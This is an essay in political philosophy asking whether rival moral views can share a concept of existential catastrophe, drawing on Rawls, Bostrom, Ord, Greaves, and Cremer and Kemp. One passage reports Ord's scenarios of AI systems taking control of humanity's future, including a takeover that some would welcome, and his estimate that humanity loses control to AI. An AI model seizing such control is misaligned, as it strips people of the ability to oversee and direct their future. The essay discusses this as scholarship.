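# Existential risk and overlapping consensus: can rival moral views share one concept of ruin?

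## What existential risk and overlapping consensus mean

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. The term comes from work since about 2000 on human extinction and the long-term future. Overlapping consensus is an older idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the phrase for agreement on political principles among people with conflicting religions and philosophies, each of whom supports the principles for their own moral reasons. Together, the two ideas raise the question of whether people who disagree about what makes a future good can still agree about what would count as ruining it.

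Suppose a Thomist and a total utilitarian sit on the same public committee. The Thomist follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that human life finds its fulfilment in God. The total utilitarian holds that we should maximise the sum of well-being over everyone who ever lives. Both want to prevent human extinction, and both vote to fund a telescope that would spot dangerous asteroids. They then consider two futures in which no disaster kills anyone. In the first, humanity stays on Earth for as long as the planet remains habitable, living in peace and modest comfort with roughly today's technology. In the second, people are gradually replaced by conscious software, which spreads through the galaxy and is very happy. The utilitarian may well judge the first future to be nearly as great a loss as extinction, and the second to be a triumph. The Thomist may see no ruin in the first future but regard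 the second as the end of humanity.

The utilitarian judges the quiet Earth mostly by counting lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) supposed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which comes to about $10^{16}$ lives. He estimated that there could be $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length if civilisation spread through space and ran minds on computers. By head count, the quiet Earth therefore has one life for every $10^{36}$ that were possible. The Thomist can accept these numbers without drawing any conclusion from them.

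So the two committee members may share one concept of existential catastrophe, or they may hold different concepts and happen to agree about asteroids. Which is true depends partly on how we define the term.

### The standard definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave the earliest of the standard definitions, which covers risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers risks that threaten either to end such life prematurely or to destroy, drastically and for good, its "potential for desirable future development". Both definitions combine extinction, which an observer could simply describe, with the loss of potential, which takes a value judgment to identify. The later definition adds the word "desirable", which makes explicit a judgment that was implicit in "potential".

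Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a dismal and irreparable way. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it in good shape and later loses everything. He regards the first two classes as purely descriptive and the other two as normative, and he concludes that the concept is "in part an evaluative notion".

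A criterion can be descriptive without being morally neutral. An engineer with no moral opinions could tell whether a civilisation had reached technological maturity, but calling it a catastrophe if a civilisation never does is a moral judgement. That judgement makes the quiet Earth a catastrophe, whatever its inhabitants think of their lives.

Even the extinction half of the definition has shifted a little. In 2002, Bostrom said that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster, and his definition assumed that "it is not worse to be alive". By 2013, it counted every premature extinction, including any that some theory of value might rate as fairly benign. The later definition therefore allows for a catastrophe that is not a loss. This makes it easier for people with opposed views to apply together, since they can agree that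 a catastrophe has occurred before they agree that it was bad.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, dropped the two-part wording. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens it. The definition doesn't mention extinction, which Ord treats as one way of getting locked into "a bad set of futures", along with the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. The describable event is now only an example, and the definition depends entirely on the evaluative term. Ord also uses "humanity" more broadly than the word suggests. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or successors to *Homo sapiens*.

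Ord had already worked on a fourth definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). The paper describes a difficulty with treating potential as something humanity either has or has lost. A totalitarian regime might take over the world and leave only a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is an existential catastrophe, then an escape centuries later would show that the loss was never permanent, which is odd. If it is not one, the definition misses exactly the kind of event people want it to catch. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The takeover then counts at the moment it happens. By "value" they meant whatever we care about, so the definition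 is little help to people who care about different things.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, turned the expected-value definition into a formula, and the formula shows exactly where the disagreement sits. Let $V$ measure how good a whole course of history is, and let $p$ be the evaluator's probabilities over those histories. Write $p_C$ for the probabilities on the supposition that some event $C$ happens, and $p_X$ for the probabilities on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

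$$E[V,p]-E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V,p]-E[V,p_X]\big)$$

The left side is the expected value that $C$ would remove. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would remove. The fraction $\alpha$ is large, and Greaves thinks 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 50% and both committee members think extinction would lose 100 units of value. The utilitarian thinks the quiet Earth would lose almost 100, so it counts. If the Thomist thinks it would lose 5, it does not. They use the same formula, probabilities and event, and differ only in $V$. If someone thinks extinction would be an improvement, the bracket is negative, and an event that changes nothing passes the test. Greaves accepts that definitions of this type pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. That depends on contested questions, such as whether it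 matters that possible people never exist and how suffering weighs against happiness.

### Rawls's method

Rawls began from a similar problem, that citizens of a democracy disagree about what human life is for but have to live under one set of basic institutions. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) called this disagreement the fact of pluralism and traced it to the wars of religion after the Reformation and the toleration that followed them. He thought the variety of views would be permanent under free institutions and might grow, and that only oppressive state power could keep everyone agreed on a single view.

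Rawls's later term, "reasonable pluralism," adds a claim about where moral disagreement comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that Rawls and his followers think deep disagreement arises not only from prejudice or self-interest, but also when people reason normally under fairly good conditions. If that is so, better education and more debate will not make a Thomist and a utilitarian agree.

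People are divided by their comprehensive doctrines, which include an account of what is valuable in life and ideals of character that guide much of a person's conduct. Thomism and utilitarianism are comprehensive doctrines. So are the liberalisms of Kant and Mill, because each bases political freedom on a larger ideal of how to live, which is autonomy for Kant and individuality for Mill. Rawls concluded that none of these doctrines could serve as the public basis of a constitution. He proposed instead a political conception of justice with three features.

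First, a political conception applies to the "basic structure", meaning society's main political, social and economic institutions and how they fit together. It offers no guidance on friendship or prayer. Second, people can accept it without accepting a comprehensive doctrine. Third, it draws on ideas already familiar in the public culture of a democracy, above all the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. Rawls credits those citizens with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good.

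An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposed doctrines all affirm the same political conception of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls's model case has three parties. A religious believer accepts the basic liberties because her faith teaches that belief must be free. A follower of Kant or Mill derives them from a wider liberal philosophy. The third party has no complete system and accepts them because the political values are weighty enough on their own. Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

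Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, an agreement that holds only while it suits each party's interests and the balance of power. Two rival states may keep a treaty for years because neither gains by breaking it, but both stand ready to break it if circumstances change. Where Catholics and Protestants tolerated one another in the sixteenth century, they did so on much the same terms, since both thought a ruler had a duty to repress heresy. Rawls's test is to imagine that one party becomes dominant and ask whether its members would still keep the principle, as they would in an overlapping consensus.

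Rawls doubted that classical utilitarians could pass this test, because their theory allows restricting some people's liberties whenever that would raise total welfare. He hoped they might find a way to revise or reinterpret the theory. His doubt matters here because Bostrom's case for prioritizing existential risk starts from a simplified theory in which the value of lives adds up, regardless of when they are lived.

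Public reason is the requirement to justify basic political decisions by reasons that other citizens can be expected to accept. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) described its core as a criterion of reciprocity, under which people who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, rather than because of domination or manipulation. Citizens may bring their religion or philosophy into political debate at any time, provided they give proper political reasons in due course. The requirement covers evidence as well as principles. Rawls had argued in 1987 that agreement on justice is worthless without agreement on how to tell whether institutions satisfy it, and he limited the admissible evidence to common sense and the uncontroversial methods and findings of science.

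Rawls applied the requirement only to judges, officials and candidates for office, and asked ordinary citizens to hold them to it. Universities, churches and newspapers may argue as they please. He also confined it to constitutional essentials (the structure of government and the basic rights of citizens) and matters of basic justice (the distribution of income, wealth and other important resources). On other questions, citizens and legislators may vote on the basis of their whole view of life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Critics have doubted that these two kinds of question can be kept separate from the rest, because almost anything a government does eventually affects rights or resources.

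### From principles of justice to a concept of risk

Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, found no discussion of existential risk in Rawls's work and scarcely any in the vast secondary literature. Their paper uses his theory to question whether justice requires democracy, not to look for a shared concept of existential risk. Work on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, offers little help either. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, observe that most of it has dealt with what individuals should do, such as where philanthropists should give. Anyone who wants a Rawlsian concept of existential risk therefore has to assemble it from the literatures on defining the term and on public reason, and from scattered work on what we owe to later generations.

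The idea of overlapping consensus does not fit the concept of existential risk without adjustment. A principle of justice tells a legislature what it may do, whereas a definition only sorts events. A Thomist and a utilitarian could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about the budget for telescopes. In practice, however, people use the definition of existential risk to set priorities. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under such a rule, the definition of catastrophe does much to determine what comes first. This seems to be the best reason for demanding a Rawlsian justification of what would otherwise be a technical term.

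The people who would need to agree are also different. Rawls drew his ideas from the culture of constitutional democracies and left relations between states for a later stage of the theory. An existential catastrophe would affect everyone, including the many people who live under other kinds of government and have no particular attachment to the idea of free and equal citizenship. Norwegians of every reasonable doctrine might accept a definition built from democratic ideas, while people elsewhere might still see it as sectarian.

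It is also unclear whether public reason applies to existential risk. Asteroid defence does not look much like a constitutional essential. Rawls came closest to the topic in 1987 when he listed the use of nuclear weapons, along with the exact boundary between church and state, among the controversial questions that nobody can remove from politics. That leaves nuclear policy open to dispute but does not settle what kinds of reasons people may use. But if nobody is left, there are no rights to protect and no resources to distribute, and it would be odd if a theory of basic justice did not address that.

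Rawls conjectured that people who first accept toleration as a truce come to value it for its own sake as they watch it work over generations. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error does not work against disasters from which nobody recovers. For the same reason, people facing existential risk lack much of the shared experience Rawls was counting on. They might still grow attached to institutions that handle smaller disasters well.

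The test of dominance carries over better. Suppose utilitarians agree to leave the quiet Earth off the list of catastrophes, then win a large and lasting majority. If they promptly put it back on the list and tax everyone to pay for space settlement, the agreed definition was only a modus vivendi.

### Content, grounds and evidence

People who call a concept of existential risk neutral, or deny that it is, can mean quite different things by "neutral". Distinguishing three of these meanings makes the argument easier to follow.

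A definition of existential risk has neutral content if a Thomist and a utilitarian, each applying it in good faith, would list the same catastrophes without borrowing the other's view of the good. "Everyone dies" comes close, but "the loss of a large fraction of expected value" does not until someone specifies $V$, the measure of value.

Rawls's ideas differ on whether the grounds for caring about existential risk must be neutral. An overlapping consensus does not need neutral grounds, because each party brings its own. Bostrom gives several possible reasons for preventing existential catastrophe: loyalty to the shared project of human history, a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, the frustration of a great many people's preferences, and the likely displeasure of a God whose masterpiece we had destroyed. Rawls approves of offering other people a reason that fits their doctrine but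 not one's own, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. Public reason is stricter. When a state decides fundamental matters in the name of preventing extinction, an appeal to God's displeasure must be accompanied by a political reason.

Neutral evidence concerns whether a particular risk is real and how large it is. Two people can agree on content and grounds and still disagree about this. Rawls's limit on admissible evidence suits asteroids, whose sizes and orbits astronomers can measure. It suits other cases less well. Bostrom thinks that most of the existential risk in the coming century may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method assigns a precise probability. Porter and Gibbons regard it as uncontroversial that asteroid impacts, nuclear holocausts and engineered pandemics are existential risks. They consider it open to debate how probable each of them is and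 whether artificial intelligence with the wrong values belongs on the list.

Success on one of these counts does not guarantee success on the others. It might be easy to document that a world government had permanently frozen technology, but the committee would still disagree about whether this had ruined anything. If a new pathogen killed everyone, that would count as ruin, but experts might disagree about whether the pathogen could do that.

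The existing literature suggests five positions on whether the concept can be neutral in any of these ways:

- Leave "value" or "potential" unspecified and protect humanity's ability to work out later what a good future would be, perhaps in the period of collective thought that Ord calls the Long Reflection.
- Count only premature human extinction, and so keep out every dispute about which surviving futures are good enough.
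- Build the definition from interests that all citizens share, as Porter and Gibbons do when they count the permanent loss of humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers.
- Look for agreement on preventing certain events, and let the adherents of each doctrine supply their own reasons for doing so.
- Give up the search for a neutral concept, because any idea of ruin worth having takes a side about what is valuable and ought to do so openly.

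## Leaving the good future undefined, and the charge of partisanship

The Thomist and the utilitarian might get further if they stopped arguing about which future is good and agreed to keep good futures possible. Ord builds what he calls a grand strategy for humanity around that idea. He defines humanity's potential as the whole range of futures still open to us, and leaves for later the question of which one to aim at. In a 2019 talk on *The Precipice*, he divided the strategy into three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. Then, in the Long Reflection, it takes as long as it needs to work out what it wants. It sets about achieving its potential only after that.

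It makes sense to prevent extinction before settling what a good future is, because people who are wrong about the good can correct the mistake later only if they are still alive and free to argue. Each side also has some reason to expect that a long, free discussion will favour its own view. A Thomist who believes reasoning will lead people towards God has more to gain from centuries of argument than from a narrow vote this year, and so does a utilitarian who believes it will lead them to utilitarianism.

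Waiting would also lose little, even by utilitarian standards. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond our reach every year, but Ord estimates the annual loss at about one part in five billion. A thousand years of discussion would therefore forfeit about one part in five million of what humanity could ever reach. A utilitarian who cares about safety at all should accept that loss.

Ord told Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, that the Long Reflection would be a public conversation, perhaps lasting centuries, which people could join if they wished. They might discuss how to govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should go on sharing certain qualities, and whether to build one unified future or let many different ones unfold under a constitution that keeps them from war. Belfield (2021) writes in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against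 Longtermism’* that proponents of the Long Reflection want no transhumanist enhancement and no substantial settlement of space until it is over. That should reassure the Thomist, because under this plan no one would fill the galaxy with happy software while she was still arguing against it.

Rawls wanted basic institutions to protect citizens' capacity to choose their own ends without ranking those ends, and Ord wants something similar for humanity. But Rawls expected disagreement about the good to last as long as free institutions do, whereas Ord hopes the Long Reflection will produce "mature theories" with which people can compare possible futures and judge which is best. If Rawls was right about reasonable pluralism, several centuries of free discussion would leave Thomists and utilitarians with better arguments but disagreeing about as much as before. Ord allows that different groups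 might pursue different futures, which would suit people who can accept one another's futures. But a Thomist who thinks that replacing people with software would be the end of humanity may still object if it happens only around other stars.

### Technological maturity and the three commitments

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that researchers in the field have a particular good future in mind even when their definitions do not mention one. Both critics worked in the field themselves, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Ord did, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe the field's founding outlook as a "techno-utopian approach" with three commitments.

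Transhumanism is the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living, as modified humans, cyborgs or digital minds, whose lives might be far longer and richer than ours. Cremer and Kemp combine it with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the far future. The three fit together because, if posthuman lives could be better than ours and vastly more numerous, a policy that makes them possible can outweigh almost anything we might do for people alive today. Cremer and Kemp present this combination as an ideal type and accept that many publications in the field endorse only parts of it.

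Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is Bostrom's typology, in which all four classes of existential catastrophe refer to a single milestone, technological maturity. The class of permanent stagnation includes both a civilisation that peacefully stops advancing and one that never recovers from collapse. They point out that the typology counts as existential catastrophes both a nuclear war that soon kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress.

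Cremer and Kemp overstate this in places. Two events can belong to one category without being equally bad, and Bostrom's typology does not commit him to thinking that these two are. Cremer and Kemp also say that, on his account, anything less than "the full exploitation of available matter" is failure. But Bostrom defines maturity by what a civilisation is able to do, and a civilisation might leave an ability unused (though he could still class such restraint as a flawed realisation if it wasted enough). One passage they quote supports their charge as it stands. Bostrom wrote that permanently foreclosing any transformative change of human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". If the Thomist's ideal policy is a permanent ban on remaking human nature, Bostrom could count that policy as an existential catastrophe.

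Ord's definition contains none of this. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that it is value-agnostic, at least in theory, but they make five objections to it and to the similar definition in terms of expected value. They say that the examples still favour a technological future, that nobody can identify threats to our potential before deciding what that potential is, and that protecting some futures closes off others. They also say that the neutral wording hides values that Bostrom at least stated openly, and that the thresholds are too vague to apply.

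### Whether the examples take sides

Cremer and Kemp observe that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on expansion into space. The New York Review of Books also noted the book's vision of descendants who colonise whole galaxies and think in ways we cannot yet understand. Ord writes that to "truly expand our potential" we would need a spacecraft that could reach another star and build a settlement there. He also counts a permanent return to foraging as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should find a long future without industry abhorrent.

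An author can be enthusiastic about one future without writing it into a definition, so the chapter on space proves little by itself. The foraging example matters more because Ord is applying the definition. He told Fitch that a catastrophe of this kind would reduce a once soaring potential to "very meager options", a claim about how many choices are left, not about the merits of farming. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he also said that a collapse counts as existential if the survivors are more likely to die out than to rebuild. Collapse would then be delayed extinction, which people could fear without valuing agriculture.

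Neither explanation fully covers foragers who live contentedly for a million years, about as long as Ord expects a typical species to last. They have lost options, but the Thomist and the utilitarian disagree about whether losing options one would never have wanted to use is ruinous.

Belfield makes the best case that Ord's definition differs from Bostrom's in substance. He argues that if humanity decided after the Long Reflection never to become posthuman or leave Earth, longtermists need not regard this as destroying its potential, since it would be one choice about how to use it. On this reading, the quiet Earth is no catastrophe if its inhabitants chose it after reflection, but it might be one if a disaster or regime forced it on them. The Thomist could probably accept that distinction.

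Ord is a little less permissive. He told Fitch that if humanity got the answers wrong about altering our bodies or settling other planets, it could "squander some of our potential". People can squander their potential only if some uses of it are better than others, regardless of what they choose. So if humanity freely chose a quiet Earth, that might still be an enormous waste by Ord's standard, even if he did not call it an existential catastrophe.

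Cremer and Kemp worry that the neutral wording can hide a researcher's values. Bostrom stated his transhumanism openly, so readers could argue with it, but a researcher who writes "potential" may bring in similar assumptions without noticing. Greaves, who is more sympathetic, lends them some support by suggesting that "potential", on its best interpretation, is theoretically equivalent to expected value. If so, anyone who uses the word to sort real events into catastrophes and non-catastrophes is already using a measure of value, whether or not they have written it down. They could easily write it down, but then the Thomist would be reading somebody's theory of the good, which Ord's approach was supposed to spare her.

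### The circularity objection

Cremer and Kemp also argue that Ord has put the phases of his strategy in an impossible order. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humanity should reach existential security before it holds the Long Reflection.
2. To tell whether it has reached existential security, humanity has to know what counts as an existential catastrophe.
3. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's potential.
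4. Humanity will settle what its potential is during the Long Reflection.

If all four are true, humanity needs the results of the discussion before it can tell whether it is safe enough to begin.

Ord can start by denying the fourth premise. If potential is the set of all futures open to us, we already know what it is, and we only have to choose from the set during the Long Reflection. We could then tell that a catastrophe had removed most of our options without having to rank them.

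*If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari's review of *The Precipice*, describes the problem with this answer. The set of all possible futures includes some full of genocide and mass suffering. If our potential includes those too, then extinction is bad partly because it deprives us of them, which is an odd thing to believe. Maheshwari suggests limiting potential to the good futures, or saying that extinction is bad because we lose our positive potential. Either change works, but both require someone to say which futures are good. Ord needs a fix of this kind anyway, since he describes losing our potential as being locked into "a bad set of futures", so the fourth premise is needed again.

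The second premise is weaker, because humanity can start preventing some existential catastrophes without a complete list of them. Cremer and Kemp grant this themselves. They say that almost nobody would want to live in certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike might remove a great many plausibly good options.

We can state this reply more exactly. Suppose that each doctrine $i$ regards some set $G_i$ of the futures now open to us as good, and that after an event $C$ only the futures in the set $F_C$ remain possible. Then $C$ is ruinous by everyone's standards if

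$$F_C \cap G_i \ \text{ is empty or nearly empty for every doctrine } i.$$

The committee can sometimes establish this without knowing what is in any of the sets. If a library burns down with all its books, we know that every reader's favourite is gone without asking what it was. Extinction likewise eliminates every good future for any doctrine whose good futures all contain people or their successors.

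Permanently frozen technology, by contrast, would remove nearly all of the utilitarian's good futures but few of the Thomist's, so they can't appeal to shared losses to decide whether to count it as an existential catastrophe. This reply to the circularity objection therefore works for extinction and a few other horrors, but not for the cases that made people want a broader definition. Cremer and Kemp take much the same view, saying that things become "far murkier" beyond extinction.

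A defender of Ord could propose a more cautious rule, under which humanity would spend the first phase avoiding every irreversible step that any serious doctrine regards as ruinous. Humanity would neither replace people with software nor permanently forbid anyone to do so. A temporary hold would satisfy both restrictions, even though they look contradictory, and judging by Ord's figure for receding galaxies, the utilitarian would lose very little by waiting. This may be the best way to understand the proposal that nobody should enhance humanity or settle space before the Long Reflection ends.

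The cautious rule has two remaining difficulties. Someone has to decide which doctrines are serious enough to get a veto, and someone has to enforce the hold worldwide, for centuries, against people who would prefer not to wait.

A related problem concerns how humanity would know that the first phase was over. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes an example in which Ord supposes that the risk of existential catastrophe is 1% per century. If it stayed there, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If it fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be

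$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-0.01\times 0.9^{k}\right)\approx 0.905,$$

because the risks over all future centuries would add up to only about 10%. The arithmetic is right, but it has to start from a probability of something in particular. The Thomist, who counts extinction and permanent tyranny, might put this century's risk at 1%. The utilitarian might add permanent stagnation and arrive at 20%, on the same evidence. The Thomist would then be ready to open the Long Reflection, and the utilitarian would think that humanity was still in great danger.

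### Choosing between futures on the way to safety

Ord's strategy assumes that humanity can reduce existential risk first and choose between values afterwards. Cremer and Kemp think this is almost certainly false, because the measures that make us safer also favour some futures over others. A transhumanist sees slowing technological progress as a risk, while other people see the risk in speeding it up. Cremer and Kemp complain that *The Precipice* recommends research on aligning advanced AI with human values, when Ord could have recommended delaying the technology, halting it or putting it under democratic control.

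A defender might answer that this is a judgment about what is feasible. Belfield argues this way about technology in general. He assumes that people can hardly stop technological development as a whole, so he prefers to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. He may be right, but he admits that one may reasonably question the assumption, and a citizen who would rather stop development will want to argue about it before the safety policy is in place.

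Surveillance is a harder case. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which in their account argues for extreme and ubiquitous surveillance and policing as a defence against existential threats. They say some people will find this appealing and others appalling. Belfield replies that longtermists need not accept the proposal, because most of the danger comes from states and large companies, so watching every individual would bring only small benefits. That estimate of where the danger lies would change if one person could make a plague at home. Anyone who thinks humanity would lose its freedom for good under permanent surveillance will see the safeguard itself as a possible form of ruin. Ord conceded something close to this when he told Fitch that institutions that must never fail might overreach, and leave our potential "diminished in a different way".

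Perhaps the most promising neutral standard in Ord's approach is control over the future. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he was not claiming that AI would cause extinction. He thought an AI system that took control and kept humans alive for its own purposes would still bring about an existential catastrophe, because we would no longer direct our future. The Thomist and the utilitarian could both agree to that, since each wants people to be in charge while the argument goes on. But Ord also described a second way for things to go well, in which AI systems take over and build a future that is "surpassingly good by our own perspective". The Thomist would probably think she had lost if that happened, though the utilitarian might happily accept the handover.

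This example is also relevant to Cremer and Kemp's complaint about vague thresholds. They ask how much of our potential an event must destroy, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable the event must be before it counts as a risk. Greaves's fraction $\alpha$ makes the first question precise, but people still have to pick a number. An event that destroys two thirds of the future's value is an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 50%, but not if $\alpha$ is 90%.

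A concept can be vague and still useful, like the poverty lines that governments set by convention. Problems arise when people group very different outcomes together and report a single number for all of them. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. The largest part of it is the one in ten he assigns to AI, which he gets from a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that we then lose control of our future. He does not claim that losing control would mean extinction, so a reader who regards only extinction as ruin cannot work out her own figure from his. Cremer and Kemp would rather study extinction risk separately from the ethics of good and bad futures.

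### Who holds the view, and who decides

Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the outlook behind the field. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They add that the main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the money comes from billionaires and millionaires.

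These figures are limited evidence. The first covers only philosophers and the second only people who joined one association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many others would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They cite Caviola and colleagues, who found that support for adding future people depends on the context, and Schubert and colleagues, who found that lay and expert intuitions overlap in some contexts but that much depends on the wording of the survey. The most important question here is whether ordinary people would regard a peaceful billion years without technological progress as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp offer only their own judgment that the idea is probably unintuitive to many. They are very likely right, and a view that combines three uncommon positions must be at least as rare as the rarest of them. They also accept that an unpopular view may be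 true.

For Rawls's purposes, a definition of ruin is sectarian if some citizens could reasonably refuse it, however popular it is. A Thomist definition would be sectarian even if 90% of citizens were Thomists, while a definition that hardly anyone has heard of might be acceptable to everybody. Cremer and Kemp's argument that people cannot apply the word "potential" without a theory of value is therefore a stronger objection than their count of how many people hold a particular theory.

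Belfield had already answered similar accusations of narrowness from Émile Torres, another critic of longtermism, before Cremer and Kemp wrote. He pointed out that Ord also appeals to virtue and to obligations to the past, and that nobody has to believe in happy simulations. Even if humanity stays on Earth until the planet becomes uninhabitable, there will be trillions of future people whose interests matter. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give us reasons to prevent extinction, but they deny that those reasons also support strong longtermism, which makes a much larger claim about how far the distant future should determine what we do now. The two sides are partly addressing different claims. Belfield shows that a Thomist can care a great deal about whether humanity has a future, but not that she should share a total utilitarian's priorities.

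Other defenders deny that an unrepresentative field is a problem. They argue that people with each moral outlook do best by their own standards if they concentrate on the part of the world they care about most, so everyone can benefit when total utilitarians dominate a small research field and people with other values dominate nearly everything else. This argument works tolerably well for research, but less well once researchers recommend policies such as global surveillance, which burden people who never specialised in the subject. The same defenders reply that democratic governments consult many other groups before they act. That offers some protection, although Cremer and Kemp note that the field's ideas have already reached the UN Secretary-General and the British government.

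Ord makes a democratic argument of his own. He told Fitch that most of the people affected by what governments do today cannot vote, because they are children or do not yet exist, and he suggested reserving seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for ombudspersons who would represent future generations. He thinks we have a good idea of what those generations would want on climate change, but allows that we cannot say exactly how they would weigh the benefits of fast technological progress against long-term survival. An ombudsperson would have to take a position on that trade-off, guided only by the opinions of living people.

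At least one political theorist has gone further than Cremer and Kemp and called Ord's grand strategy antidemocratic and elitist. This seems unfair to the Long Reflection, since a public conversation that anyone may join over several centuries is hardly a plan for rule by experts. The charge has more force against the first phase, before that conversation, when somebody has to build norms and institutions meant to keep existential risk low forever. Cremer and Kemp ask who the "we" is that will steer humanity to safety. Maheshwari doubts that humanity can do it as a group, because it has no procedure for making rational decisions collectively. In practice, some smaller group would do the steering, and Rawls's criterion of reciprocity would require them to justify their safeguards to the citizens who have to live under them. A promise to discuss the safeguards later doesn't meet that requirement,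 because a transhumanist who grows old and dies under a ban on enhancement gains nothing from knowing that people will debate the ban in three hundred years.

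## Counting only human extinction

The telescope vote suggests that the Thomist and the utilitarian could agree more simply by defining an existential catastrophe as premature human extinction and nothing else. They disagree about empty planets and happy digital minds, but both can recognise human extinction without a theory of the good. They could debate other catastrophes under another name. This definition would also suit people who find "existential" an odd word for a global dictatorship. Greaves has some sympathy with them, since many of the broader catastrophes aren't obviously about the existence of anything, but she keeps the broader usage for continuity with earlier work.

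Cremer and Kemp come close to proposing this. They argue that the existing definitions run together four subjects that scholars could study separately:

- Extinction ethics is the study of how good or bad it would be for humanity to die out.
- Existential ethics is the study of better and worse forms of society, now and in the distant future. Arguments about dystopia and about humanity's potential belong here.
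- Research on catastrophic risks deals with the causes and probability of global catastrophes.
- Research on extinction risks deals with whatever raises the probability of human extinction, including global catastrophes.

Cremer and Kemp regard the two kinds of ethics as mainly philosophical and the two kinds of risk as suited to scientific analysis. An epidemiologist with no opinion about space settlement could estimate the chance that a pathogen would kill everyone, and both committee members could use her estimate.

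An extinction-only definition can still take smaller disasters into account. Cremer and Kemp think it naive to ask whether climate change is an existential risk if that means adding up its effects to see whether they would kill everybody. They would ask how much it raises the overall probability of extinction, given how vulnerable societies are and how they respond. On this approach, a famine that killed one person in ten could matter a great deal if it made nuclear war more likely.

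Cremer and Kemp do not think the separation can be complete. In their view, risk analysis will always depend partly on values, and scholars still have to discuss existential ethics to judge whether a safeguard is proportionate. Researchers also have to imagine how humanity might die out, and Cremer and Kemp suspect that the stories researchers find plausible partly reflect their preferences. But people with opposed values would at least be estimating the probability of the same event.

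### Which humans, and when

Human extinction is harder to describe than it looks. Greaves begins with the obvious wording, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species, and finds that it needs several revisions.

Counting every human extinction as a catastrophe is too broad, because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. If people lasted as long as physics allows, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Greaves therefore counts only premature extinction, which raises the question of what would be too early. For a total utilitarian, extinction is premature if many more good lives were still possible. Someone who thinks that a species has a natural lifespan, as a person does, might not consider extinction premature if humanity died out peacefully after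 several million years.

The committee could avoid this dispute by setting a cutoff date, such as 2200, and counting only extinction before it. Almost anyone who regrets extinction at all would call extinction before then premature, and a programme to find asteroids hardly needs to look further ahead. The date would be arbitrary, and the utilitarian would probably accept it only as an agenda for current work, not as an account of what matters.

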